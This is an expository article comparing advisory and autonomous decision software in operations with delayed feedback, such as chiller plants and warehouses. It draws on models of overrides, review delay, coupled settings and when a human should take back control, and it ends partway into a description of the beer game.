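# Advisory and autonomous decision systems in complex operations with delayed feedback

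## Advice, automatic execution and delayed feedback

Many operations depend on decisions that someone has to make repeatedly, such as how cold to make the water in a cooling plant, how many cases to order for a warehouse, or how much of a drug to give a patient. An advisory system is software that recommends actions, which a person must approve or carry out. An autonomous system carries out its own decisions within limits that people set, and people can stop it. The operator is the person who runs the process and receives the advice, such as a plant operator, buyer, store manager or clinician.

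The same software could often either give advice or carry it out, so an organisation with a good advisory system has to ask what it would gain or lose by letting the software act. One view is that advice yields only a limited part of the gain from automatic execution, especially in operations with many linked settings and delayed results. Few researchers have tested this view directly.

### A chiller plant and its settings

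A chiller plant makes the cold water that air-conditions a large building. Chillers draw heat out of the water, pumps circulate the water, and cooling towers outside release the heat by evaporation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment firm Trane used learning software to control two such plants. One served a university campus, the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the software read 50 measurements and chose new settings.

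One of the plants had twelve settings. Seven varied continuously, including the water temperature at each of three chillers, the temperature at the cooling towers and the flow through the condenser pumps. The other five were the numbers of machines to run, which could be combined in 432 ways. If each continuous setting is limited to four values, there are 4⁷ × 432, or about seven million, combinations (Luo and colleagues estimate on the order of ten million). An operation with this many settings to choose at once is called high-dimensional.

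The plant is hard to run because its settings are coupled: the best value for each depends on the others, so changing one alone may do harm. If the settings were independent, an engineer could tune them one at a time and finish after 45 trials. The cooling towers use more power to produce colder water, but the chillers then don't have to work as hard. The best water temperature depends on the weather, the building's demand for cooling and the number of machines running. The best number of chillers also depends on the load. At about 200 tons (one ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), two chillers used more energy than one, but at 800 tons they used less.

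A made-up example shows why coupling matters for advice in particular. Let *x* and *y* be two settings, with 0 for today's value and 1 for the recommended value, and let the wasted energy be 5(*x* − *y*)² + (*x* + *y* − 2)². Today's waste is 4. It falls to 0 if the operator makes both changes but rises to 6 if the operator makes only one. In that last case, adherence, the share of recommendations that operators carry out as given, is 50%, and the plant is worse off than if the operator had ignored the advice. An override, a decision to depart from a recommendation, can therefore make the recommendations that the operator did accept harmful.

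### The process's delay and the reviewer's delay

Delayed feedback is a gap of minutes to months between an action and the evidence of its effect. A single plant can have several such gaps. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes. Chillers may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so whoever turns one off must be sure that the others can meet demand for that long. The order in which the chillers start up can change only every few weeks, and Luo and colleagues left that setting out of the experiment because its timescale was so different from the others.

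Feedback is even slower in warehouses. If a supplier takes six weeks to deliver, a buyer who orders too little today will place several more orders before finding out. Players in this position tend to over-order in the beer game, a laboratory simulation of a supply chain with shipping delays. The swings in orders grow as they pass up the chain, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

All of that delay comes from the process and would exist whoever was in charge. Review delay is the time that human approval adds between a recommendation and its execution, and an organisation can remove it by changing its rules. How much it matters depends on how fast the operation moves. The chiller plant has 288 five-minute steps in a day, each with up to twelve settings, so an operator who approved everything would check up to 3,456 values a day. If approval took twenty minutes, each set of values would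 be based on readings four steps old. In the warehouse, an order that waits a day for a signature arrives after 43 days instead of 42, a difference that probably nobody would notice.

Hobbs and Li (2023) make much the same distinction in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. They consider approval of each action suitable for discrete choices with long periods between them, such as planning a trajectory, and supervision suitable where human decisions may be too slow. This is an aerospace design judgement without experimental support, but it agrees with the arithmetic above.

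In slow operations, review takes relatively little time, but the reviewer also has the least evidence to judge by. A buyer who overrides a recommendation in March may not see the result until May, and by then a promotion or a competitor's price cut has made it hard to tell whether the override was wise.

### Degrees of automation

Engineers have been trying for decades to rank the arrangements between pure advice and full autonomy. The best-known scale, which has ten levels, goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on controlling undersea vehicles remotely. In the wording that later writers made standard, a person does everything at level one. The computer offers options at level two, narrows them at level three and suggests one at level four. At level five it executes its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six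 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At levels seven to nine it acts first and tells the person less at each successive level. At level ten it acts without regard to the person.

An advisory system operates at levels two to five, with level five requiring approval of each action. An autonomous system, as defined above, operates at levels six to nine. Level ten falls outside the definition because nobody can stop the software.

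In exception review, the software acts on routine cases and passes the rest to a person, so the level of automation varies from case to case. This also changes the operator's job. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* described work in which automation left operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

A single scale of automation also mixes up different kinds of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced it with four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. This scheme is more useful for comparing advice with autonomy. A good advisory system and an autonomous system may gather and analyse information in the same way and choose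 the same action, but with the advisory system a person decides whether to carry it out.

Everyday language tends to hide this difference. "Human in the loop" can mean that nothing happens without a person's approval, or only that someone receives reports. Hobbs and Li use it in the first sense. They say "on the loop" for a person who supervises software that acts independently, and "out of the loop" for software that acts largely without a person. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that "human in the loop" conflates a control loop, where a person's decision changes what the machine does, with an information loop, where a person is only told what it does. They argue that vendors and regulators then use the phrase to offer the reassurance of a control loop for systems that have only an information loop. They recommend asking who is involved, what those people can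 see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect.

In the terms used above, the chiller plant's software was an autonomous system with guardrails, although Luo and colleagues call its outputs "recommendations". Once an operator switched on AI control, the building's control system applied the software's settings without anyone approving each one. The plant had 59 guardrails, which are fixed limits on the actions a system may take. Operators could switch the software off at any time, and control returned automatically to the old rules if the software broke a constraint by too much or failed to produce an action. Google's data centres had earlier moved from advice to direct control after operators reported that carrying out the advice took too much effort, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018).

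Four arrangements cover most of what researchers compare:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the action | Who executes it | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, human alone | Operator | Operator | Every action |
| HA, human with advice | Operator, after seeing a recommendation | Operator, or software once the operator approves | Every action |
| A, algorithm alone | Software | Software | Nothing, unless someone stops the software |
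| AE, algorithm with exception review | Software in routine cases, operator in the rest | Software in routine cases, operator in the rest | The exceptions |

Under H ("human alone"), the operator usually still has conventional automation and lacks only the newer software. Most chiller plants, for example, follow a Sequence of Operations, a fixed set of rules for starting machines and setting targets. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) uses "automated" for equipment of this kind, which follows rigid rules and cannot deviate from them.

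### A weak claim and a strong claim

The claim that advice falls short has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that advice captures only part of the available gain in practice. The strong version is that improving the advice cannot capture the rest while a person must execute each action.

It helps to write the captured share down. If *C* is the cost of running the operation under each arrangement, with the same software behind HA and A, then

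share captured = [*C*(H) − *C*(HA)] / [*C*(H) − *C*(A)].

The weak claim is that this share usually comes out below one. The strong claim is that it stays below one however good the advice becomes. (If the software alone does no better than the operator alone, there is no gain to capture and the ratio means nothing.)

Evidence for the weak claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for the strong one. If operators ignore half the recommendations because the screen is confusing, that supports only the weak claim, since a better screen might fix the problem. To support the strong claim, a researcher needs to find a cause that no improvement to the advice would remove, such as review delay in a fast process or a need for more actions per hour than a person can execute.

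A lack of information cannot be the cause. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has some information, receives a signal from an AI system and then makes a decision. By its definitions, someone who used both sources perfectly would do at least as well, on average, as the software's signal alone would allow, and so at least as well as the autonomous system, because that person could always ignore the other information and follow the software. The strong claim therefore has to rest on something this ideal leaves out, either the time and effort of execution or mistakes in using advice that persist when the advice improves.

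The share can also exceed one, because operators often know relevant facts that the software does not. Luo and colleagues report that facility managers at the chiller plants could tell whether a particular situation broke a constraint but struggled to list all the constraints in advance. HA may beat A where such knowledge matters often. If it matters only occasionally, AE might keep most of the knowledge's value without slowing other decisions, provided that the software refers the right cases to operators.

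### Why two arms do not settle the question

Suppose a plant costs 100 a day to run under H and 88 under A. HA might then cost 88 if operators carry out all the advice promptly, a captured share of 100%. It might cost 96 (33%) if they are slow or selective, 103 (−25%) if they carry out interdependent recommendations piecemeal, or 86 (117%) if they catch the few cases where the software lacks a fact. A study comparing only A with H would not show which of these results to expect.

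A study that compares only the assisted person (HA) with the person alone (H) doesn't measure how well the software does alone. If advice reduces the cost from 100 to 95, the study can't show whether those five units are nearly all of the possible improvement or a small part of it. Amin and colleagues call the result augmentation if the assisted person does better than the person alone, and complementarity if the assisted person does better than both the person alone and the software alone.

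The chiller experiment is an example of the first gap. Autonomous software saved about 9% of energy on the campus and 13% at the mixed-use building compared with Trane's rule-based controller. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so the baseline was probably harder to beat than an average plant's. No operator worked from the software's advice at either site, so the experiment doesn't show how much energy advice would have saved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work as two live field experiments but doesn't call it a broad, durable rollout.

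Results from another study can't safely replace the missing arm either. Savings at the chiller plants were larger in cool weather and at low load, so a trial of advice at another site and in another season would differ for reasons unrelated to advice.

A trial can sometimes provide partial evidence about how an algorithm would perform alone, even if the algorithm never decides a case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. The judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score only in randomly selected cases. No arm of the trial let the algorithm decide, but the researchers could compute its recommendation for every case and so put bounds on how well it would have done alone. Advice did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.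 The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge did with or without advice, mostly because it recommended cash bail for people who would not have offended if released.

This result comes from one score in one courtroom, a very different setting from a cooling plant, but A did look worse than HA there. The case also shows that adherence can be a misleading measure of reliance. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge had seen it, and in 69.9% of the cases where the judge had not.

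The method is hard to apply to operations with delayed feedback. The researchers could treat each bail case separately, but in a chiller plant, the software's choice at 10:00 would have changed the water temperature at 10:05, and therefore the software's next choice. A log of rejected recommendations provides little evidence of how the plant would have run if the software had been in control, because each recommendation responded to conditions that the operators' actions had produced.

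The remaining option is to run HA and A side by side, but delay complicates this too. Luo and colleagues alternated control daily and discarded the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects would not be attributed to the other. If a supplier takes six weeks to deliver, alternating days would be useless, because most of the stock arriving under one arrangement would have been ordered under the other. A fair test would need separate warehouses or blocks of several months, with enough warehouses or blocks to average out chance differences such as a good season.

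## Theory: what limits the gain from advice

### The case against any limit

Amin and colleagues reason that an ideal user of advice achieves at least the full gain from automatic execution, because the user departs from a recommendation only when private information (relevant facts that the software lacks) makes another action better. Anyone who thinks that advice has a limit has to show where this reasoning fails.

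Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, put the argument into a small mathematical game, which they designed to find out when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The machine is considering an action whose value to the person, *U*, it doesn't know for certain. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for an answer, or do nothing, which is worth 0. If the person approves exactly those actions for which *U* is positive, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

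Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }.

Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never the worse choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the machine learns from the person's answer whether *U* is above or below zero.

In a hypothetical case, software proposes to shut down a chiller. In 80% of cases the shutdown saves 10. In the other 20% a pump is awaiting repair, which only the operator knows, and the shutdown loses 20. If the software acts immediately, the average gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the operator can first block all the bad shutdowns and no others, the average gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

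Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model an operator who makes mistakes, approving with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more erratic judgement. In the chiller case, an operator with β = 10 approves 73% of the good shutdowns and 12% of the bad ones, for an average gain of 5.4, which is still better than the software alone. At β = 20, the operator approves 62% of the good and 27% of the bad, and the gain drops to 3.9, slightly less than the software alone. An operator can therefore have private information, judge correctly most of the time, and still make the outcome worse than if the software had acted alone.

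How much human error is tolerable depends on the software's uncertainty about *U*. With no uncertainty, waiting for approval is best only if the person never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a machine with too much uncertainty keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

In this game, approval takes no time or effort, the person judges a single action that stands alone, and a rational person knows what the action is worth. Each of these conditions can fail in real operations.

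### Bad overrides

In an illustrative year of 1,000 decisions, each recommendation is worth 10 more than the old practice if carried out, so full adherence would gain 10,000. Operators override 300 of the recommendations. In 100 of those cases, the operator knows something useful and does better than the recommendation by 5. In the other 200, the operator does worse by 12. The overrides add 500 and lose 2,400, a net loss of 1,900, which leaves 81% of the possible gain.

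If *g* is the share of overrides that are good, the overrides break even when 5*g* = 12(1 − *g*), so *g* = 12/17, or about 71%. In the example, 33% of the operators' overrides were good. In general, the break-even share is *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the average gain from a good override and *L* is the average loss from a bad one. This share doesn't depend on the number of overrides. Halving the overrides without changing the mix of good and bad would halve the loss, but an organisation that wants its overrides to break even has to raise the share of good ones.

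If the operators had made only the 100 good overrides, they would have captured 105% of the gain. Forbidding all overrides would avoid the losses that reduced the captured gain to 81%, but it would also give up the extra 5%. A selective rule might do better. Suppose that requiring a written reason stopped 150 of the bad overrides and 25 of the good ones. The net loss would fall from 1,900 to 225, but overrides would still be slightly harmful, because only 60% of the remaining ones would be good.

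The size of the loss in a real operation has to be measured. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment in which merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77%. Their review of earlier work also suggests several causes, which call for different remedies. A record of past results might help operators who overrate their own judgement. Better recommendations would do little, though, for operators with other goals, such as warehouse workers who may choose a larger box than the software suggested because it is easier to pack.

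Bad overrides therefore support the weak claim more than the strong one, because an organisation can reduce them through training, clearer explanations or limits on when operators may override, while still requiring approval.

### The operator's attention

Approval takes time even when the operator's judgement is perfect. In an illustrative plant, software recommends new values for twenty settings every five minutes, or 240 recommendations an hour. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take two hours of operator time for every hour of operation. Two operators could just keep up if they never took a break. A single operator would have to let half of the recommendations lapse or spend only 15 seconds on each.

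An operator can also fall behind without being fully occupied. In the simplest model of a queue, where recommendations arrive at random and review times vary, the average time from arrival to approval is *s*/(1 − ρ). Here *s* is the average review time and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. If reviews average 30 seconds, an operator who is busy half the time approves a recommendation one minute after it arrives, on average. For an operator who is busy 90% of the time, the average is five minutes, by which point the software has produced a new recommendation.

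The operator could approve all twenty settings as one package. At two minutes per package, review would take only 24 minutes per hour, but the operator would have six seconds for each setting. An operator who checks that quickly is unlikely to notice the one value that private information would have ruled out, so formal approval would remain but lose most of its benefit.

*Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) examines how careful a tired operator should be. It models an operator who handles a stream of similar tasks, such as scanning luggage at an airport. The operator can do each task with normal or high care, or skip it, and can also rest when overloaded. Careful work earns a larger reward but takes longer and tires the operator faster, and every waiting task incurs a penalty. The operator works fastest under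 moderate strain and more slowly when bored or overwhelmed.

Gupta and Srivastava computed the policy with the best long-run result. High care was not always optimal, because it delayed later tasks and made them slower still. The best choice depended on queue length and the operator's condition. They chose the model's numbers for illustration and did not measure any operators. They also assumed that the support system knows how tired the operator is, perhaps from brain-wave or eye-tracking equipment, and that the operator follows its suggestions.

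Reviewing only exceptions saves attention, but someone has to decide what counts as an exception. Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied this problem for social media in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. In the paper's model, the software immediately decides whether to keep or remove each post and may also send it for human review. A reviewer always finds out how harmful the post is, but posts that wait too long drop out of view before a reviewer reaches them.

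Platforms commonly send a post for review if its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng show that this wastes reviewers' time. The thresholds don't account for how uncertain the estimate is, so reviewers may see borderline posts that the software classifies reliably and miss others that it doesn't. They also don't account for the queue, so reviewers are overwhelmed on busy days and idle on quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng's alternative sends a post for review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the software exceeds the estimated loss from making other posts wait.

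They compared this form of exception review (AE) with software alone (A) and human review alone (H) by measuring regret, the extra loss relative to a benchmark with the same limited number of reviewers. In the worst cases, regret under A or H grows at least in proportion to the longest time that posts stay in view, while regret under AE grows at most with the square root of that time. If posts stayed in view nine times as long, the lower bound for A and H would be nine times higher and the upper bound for AE three times higher. These bounds are proved in a model that assumes reviewers have perfect judgement, so they probably overstate how well human review performs.

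Limited attention supports the strong claim better than bad overrides do. Reviewing 240 recommendations at 30 seconds each takes two hours, so one person can't keep up with 240 an hour, however good the recommendations are. But this limit applies only where decisions are frequent. At the same pace, a buyer with 200 order lines a day could review all of them in 100 minutes.

### Review delay

Suppose that a reading, such as a water temperature, is off target by *x*, and that a controller corrects it in proportion to the error it observed *T* minutes earlier:

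*x*′(*t*) = −*k* *x*(*t* − *T*).

The left side is the rate at which the error changes, and *k* is the strength of the correction. With *k* = 0.1 per minute, the controller pushes the reading back each minute by 10% of the observed error. Without a delay, any positive *k* would bring the error to zero, but with a delay the correction continues after the error has disappeared, pushes the reading past the target and starts a swing in the other direction.

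Such swings stop dying out at the point where a swing of constant size, *x* = cos(ω*t*) with frequency ω, solves the equation. Substituting it makes the left side −ω sin(ω*t*) and the right side −*k* cos(ω*t* − ω*T*). The two sides are equal if ω = *k* and ω*T* = π/2, which gives *kT* = π/2, or about 1.57. Errors die out below that value and grow above it. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) states the exact condition for stability as 0 < *kT* < π/2.

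Errors can swing widely even in a stable system. According to *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020), they must oscillate on their way to zero once *kT* exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. A plant manager who wants to avoid oscillation therefore has to use a correction less than a quarter as strong as the largest stable one.

In a hypothetical plant that responds ten minutes after a change, a twenty-minute approval step raises *T* from 10 to 30 minutes and lowers the upper limit on *k* from 0.157 to 0.052 per minute. A control rule with *k* = 0.1 per minute would settle the plant if changes were executed automatically (*kT* = 1), but would cause growing swings if they had to wait for approval (*kT* = 3).

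Weakening the correction can restore stability, but the plant would recover more slowly. At the strongest setting that doesn't force oscillation, an error eventually shrinks by about 63% every *T* minutes, which is every ten minutes with automatic execution and every thirty with approval.

By the same arithmetic, a short approval delay matters little in slow operations. If the process takes 30 days to respond and approval adds an hour, the delay rises from 720 hours to 721, and the usable correction strength falls by 0.14%. Even a week's wait for approval would reduce it by only about 19%. The reduction depends on the review delay relative to the process delay, so slow feedback, such as six weeks in a warehouse, is not by itself a reason to choose autonomy over approval.

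The equation describes a fairly simple controller that does not account for corrections already on their way. Software with an accurate model of the plant can subtract their expected effect and correct more strongly. Laboratory experiments on delayed systems have found that people often fail to do this. But even the best controller can't respond to a disturbance before the delay has passed. If small random disturbances add up over time, the part of the error's variance that no controller can remove is proportional to *T*. Approval that triples the delay therefore triples this minimum, however good the advice is. This result is the firmest theoretical basis for the strong claim.

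### Coupled settings

The earlier example of wasted energy showed that half-accepted advice can do harm when settings are coupled. A more general cost formula shows how often operators must accept the advice to avoid this. Near the best operating point, engineers often approximate the cost of being off target by

cost = ½ **e**ᵀ*H***e**,

where **e** lists how far each setting is from its best value and the matrix *H* describes how errors combine. In an illustrative plant with two settings, both now at 0 and both best at 1, let

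*H* = [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]].

The cost is ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) − 0.9*e*₁*e*₂. Because of the last term, two errors in the same direction largely cancel. At today's settings both errors are −1 and the cost is 0.1. If the operator makes both recommended changes, the cost falls to 0, but if the operator makes only one, the last term becomes zero and the cost rises to 0.5, five times today's.

Suppose operators accept each change independently with probability *p*. The average cost is then (1 − *p*)(0.1 + 0.9*p*), which is below 0.1 only if *p* exceeds 8/9, or about 89%. The table compares this with a system in which operators accept or reject the two changes together.

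| Chance of acceptance | Cost, separate approval | Share captured | Cost, package approval | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.275 | −175% | 0.050 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.219 | −119% | 0.030 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.091 | 9% | 0.010 | 90% |
| 95% | 0.048 | 52% | 0.005 | 95% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

With separate approval, an adherence of 90% captures only 9% of the available gain. The coupling in this example is strong. If the 0.9 in the matrix were 0.6, advice would be worth having once *p* passed one third, and if it were below 0.5, changing only one setting would never be worse than changing neither. The assumption of independent acceptance is also pessimistic, since an operator who understands that the settings belong together will tend to accept or reject both.

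Packages prevent half-made changes, but they make it awkward for an operator to use private information about a single setting. Suppose the operator knows the first setting must stay at 0 because a valve is stuck. Rejecting the package leaves the cost at 0.1. A better advisory system would let the operator hold the first setting at 0 and would then recalculate the second. The best value for the second setting is then 0.1 instead of 1, which gives a cost of 0.095. This is only slightly better than rejecting the package, but changing the second setting to 1 as originally advised would raise the cost to 0.5.

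Sometimes, too, an early step makes sense only if a particular later step follows. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet analyse this with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action brings a reward and moves the operation to a new state. At each step the operator follows the software's policy with probability θ and the old practice otherwise. In their main example, the software recommends moving into a state that the operator normally avoids, for instance by treating a patient with a newly introduced drug. From there, the action the software recommends next leads to a good outcome, while the operator's usual action leads to a bad one.

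With one choice of the model's parameters, the old practice earns 0.50 and full adherence to the advice earns 0.55. At 50% adherence the return drops to 0.275, and it stays below 0.50 until adherence passes 95%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence strictly between 0 and 100%, there are operations in which advice that would be optimal if fully followed makes the result worse than the old practice by an arbitrarily large amount.

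Their remedy is to design the advice for operators' actual level of adherence. If operators are unlikely to complete a risky sequence, the software shouldn't recommend the first step. Advice chosen this way does at least as well on average as the old practice. It still doesn't close the gap with autonomy, because the best achievable return rises with adherence.

One objection to this model is that it treats overrides as random, or in one version as worst-case behaviour, whereas a good operator overrides for a reason. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also show that mixing the software's policy with the old practice can work better than either alone. When they change the reward of one state so that neither policy is optimal, 50% adherence yields 0.775, compared with 0.55 for full adherence. If the software's policy is optimal, no mixture can do better. The effect of coupling on advice therefore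 depends on how good the software is, and an organisation with mediocre software may be better off with operators who sometimes ignore it.

### Learning from late results

The theory so far assumes that the operator and the software know what each action is worth. In practice both have to learn it, and delayed feedback makes that harder. The buyer who overrode a recommendation in March, for example, could not easily tell in May whether that had been wise.

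Late results can also distort software's estimates. In *Smooth Sequential Optimisation with Delayed Feedback*, Chennu, Martin and colleagues (2021) simulated an algorithm that repeatedly divided 1,000 cases among fifteen options and learned from the responses which option was best. Each simulation ran for 300 rounds, and responses arrived one to five rounds late on average. The algorithm underestimated rewards at first, because few responses had come in, and then overestimated them as late responses accumulated. The share of cases it gave to the best option swung widely, especially in the first 25 rounds, and longer delays made the swings last longer.

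Averaging over past estimates reduced the variation by a factor of up to 3.8. It also made the algorithm slower to adapt, although the total loss from choosing poor options did not rise much. Chennu and colleagues, who worked for Apple, based some of their simulations on the company's own rewards and delays. Their cases didn't affect one another, which makes the task easier than running a plant, where yesterday's settings influence today's readings.

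Software can also learn to give worse advice if nobody records overrides. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the recommendations were worth 10 each, but operators' overrides lowered the average to 8.1. Software that assumed operators followed every recommendation would value its recommendations at 8.1 each. It might then switch to a policy worth 9 if operators followed that one fully. Recording what operators did would fix this error, so it is more a reason to keep better logs than a reason for autonomy.

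Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) in which a person receives advice on whether to act, for instance by taking a biopsy, and sees the result only if they act. If the person rejects a recommendation to take a biopsy, no laboratory result will show whether the machine was right. Under some conditions, even a perfectly rational person never learns how accurate the machine is and keeps overruling it from time to time indefinitely. These mistakes can persist even when the advice is good, so better recommendations wouldn't prevent some bad overrides.

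Exception review has a similar problem. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the software gets feedback only on posts that a person has reviewed, so sending reviewers only the doubtful cases would leave other errors undiscovered. Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve some review for cases chosen mainly to teach the software. They allow only one such post to wait at a time so that these cases don't use up the reviewers' capacity.

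Autonomy makes the record cleaner because the logged action is the one that took place. It doesn't shorten the wait for results, and it removes the operators' stated reasons for overriding advice, which may be the only way the software's designers learn that, for example, a pump is awaiting repair. Theory gives no general reason to prefer an autonomous or an advisory system for learning alone.

### When a person should take back control

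An organisation can choose which decisions to hand over and when to take them back.

Economists studied the first of these choices long before it applied to software. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) trace it to Aghion and Tirole (1997), who found that delegation becomes attractive when the agent is well informed and has similar goals, and to Dessein (2002), who related the best form of organisation to how similar the goals are. Those models assume the agent's bias is known, whereas Herrmann and colleagues let the person be uncertain about both the software's goals and its accuracy.

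They find that handing over every possible decision requires total trust in the software, even if the goals are identical, meaning that on learning that the software expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the person comes to expect at least *t* too. If the goals may differ, they must be very nearly aligned. Handing over only one kind of decision requires much less.

Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet that pays 1 if it rains and costs *x*. The person puts the chance of rain at 50%. The software always estimates 60% or 40%, but the person believes it is underconfident, and that rain is certain when the estimate is 60% and impossible when it is 40%. Given these beliefs, the person should let the software choose whether to bet. If *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the software will bet only when rain is coming, and at other prices it will do what the person would have done anyway.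 Yet the person disagrees with the software's estimates and would sometimes want to overrule it after seeing them. In a cooling plant, similar reasoning might justify automatic control of pump speeds while an operator approves chiller shutdowns. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which they concede rarely holds in practice.

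The choice can also be one of degree. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a model that optimises how much authority a recommendation receives relative to an organisation's established procedures, without changing the recommendation itself. That authority should depend mainly on external validation and the risks involved, not on the software's reported confidence in its output.

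For the second choice, when to take control back, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, derive a simple rule. Let *v* be the future cost that the operator expects to save by taking over, *h* the cost of taking over, including the effort of switching attention, and *p* the chance that the attempt succeeds. An attempt saves *pv* on average and costs *h*, so it is worthwhile if

*v* ≥ *h*/*p*.

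If a takeover costs 6 and works half the time, the operator should wait until the expected saving from a successful takeover reaches 12. With a 90% chance of success, the threshold is 6.7. After taking over, the operator should keep control unless the software's expected advantage covers the switching costs on both sides, so that small changes in conditions don't cause repeated handovers.

Banik and Hovakimyan assume that the person and the software share a goal, that each controls the system in a known way, and that the task has a fixed end. In a companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), they interpret *p* as the operator's tendency to intervene, which may fall with fatigue or excessive trust. When the task was to hold a small drone at a set altitude, switching by the rule performed better than permanent human control or permanent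 autonomy. They leave determining *p* for real operators to future work.

An organisation that doesn't know how well the person and the software perform could learn from experience when to switch control between them. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) presents an algorithm for this, which weighs the quality of the outcome against the amount of human control and the number of switches. For simplicity, it assumes that switching doesn't affect how the person behaves. This assumption is doubtful in an automated plant, where an operator who rarely takes control may lose practice.

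*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed of these models. The model is based on the observation that failures in AI systems tend to come in clusters. For example, a coding agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file, and the result of that edit may mislead it again. The paper represents this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In records of coding agents and of agents performing other multi-step tasks, models with this kind of memory predicted later failures better than models without it, although the test data for the coding comparison contained only 52 incidents.

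In their model, a supervisor switches between human-directed work with AI assistance (HA) and autonomous operation (A). Under HA, the supervisor also decides how much effort to put into checking. Human direction costs more, but checking makes one incident less likely to lead to another. A recent cluster of incidents can therefore justify keeping a person in charge even after the work has recovered, while a quiet period makes it reasonable to return control to the autonomous system.

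Yan and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator to switch between autonomy and human direction, and compared it with keeping either one throughout. On their overall score, where higher is better, switching scored −93.6 against −98.1 for permanent autonomy when both began under autonomy, and −94.7 against −96.0 for permanent human direction when both began under human direction. The best division of time was very sensitive to conditions. Starting from autonomy, the policy kept a person in charge 46.4% of the time in the standard case, 0.9% when incidents triggered one another half as strongly, and 73.6% when they did so one and a half times as strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%.

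These percentages depend on numbers that Yan and colleagues chose and on their assumptions that checking reduces the spread of incidents and that the AI's policy stays fixed. In their model, the supervisor controls how soon a switch is likely to happen but not the exact moment, so it doesn't cover an emergency stop.

Yan and colleagues' model assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly, and this is the assumption that matters most for operations with delayed feedback. They acknowledge that late detection would let incidents accumulate before anyone took over, and that this might make continuous supervision more valuable than waiting for a warning. The size of that advantage would depend on how long the delay is compared with how long an incident's effects last. They leave late detection for later research, so a buyer with a six-week lead time, or a doctor waiting for a drug to take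 effect, can't yet use their model to decide when to step in.

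## Laboratory experiments on people controlling delayed systems

The models above assume that operators make certain mistakes, such as overriding advice at random. Researchers have mostly used games to study which mistakes people actually make when results arrive late. In a game, every player faces the same conditions, and a computer can calculate what a good policy would have cost. These experiments usually compare unaided people (H) with a computed benchmark, or with other unaided people who have more practice or information. Few include a group that receives advice.

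### How the beer game works

MIT developed the beer game to introduce management students to the behaviour of economic systems. Four players run a supply chain for one brand of beer, as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week a player receives a delivery, receives an order from the next player down the chain and ships as much as the stock allows. Any shortfall becomes a backlog that the player still owes. The player's only decision is then how much to order from the next player up the chain or, at the factory, how much to brew.

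An order usually takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive, so a player waits at least four weeks, and longer if the supplier has run out. The factory always waits three weeks. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case of backlog costs $1 a week. The players try to keep the team's total cost low, but they may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

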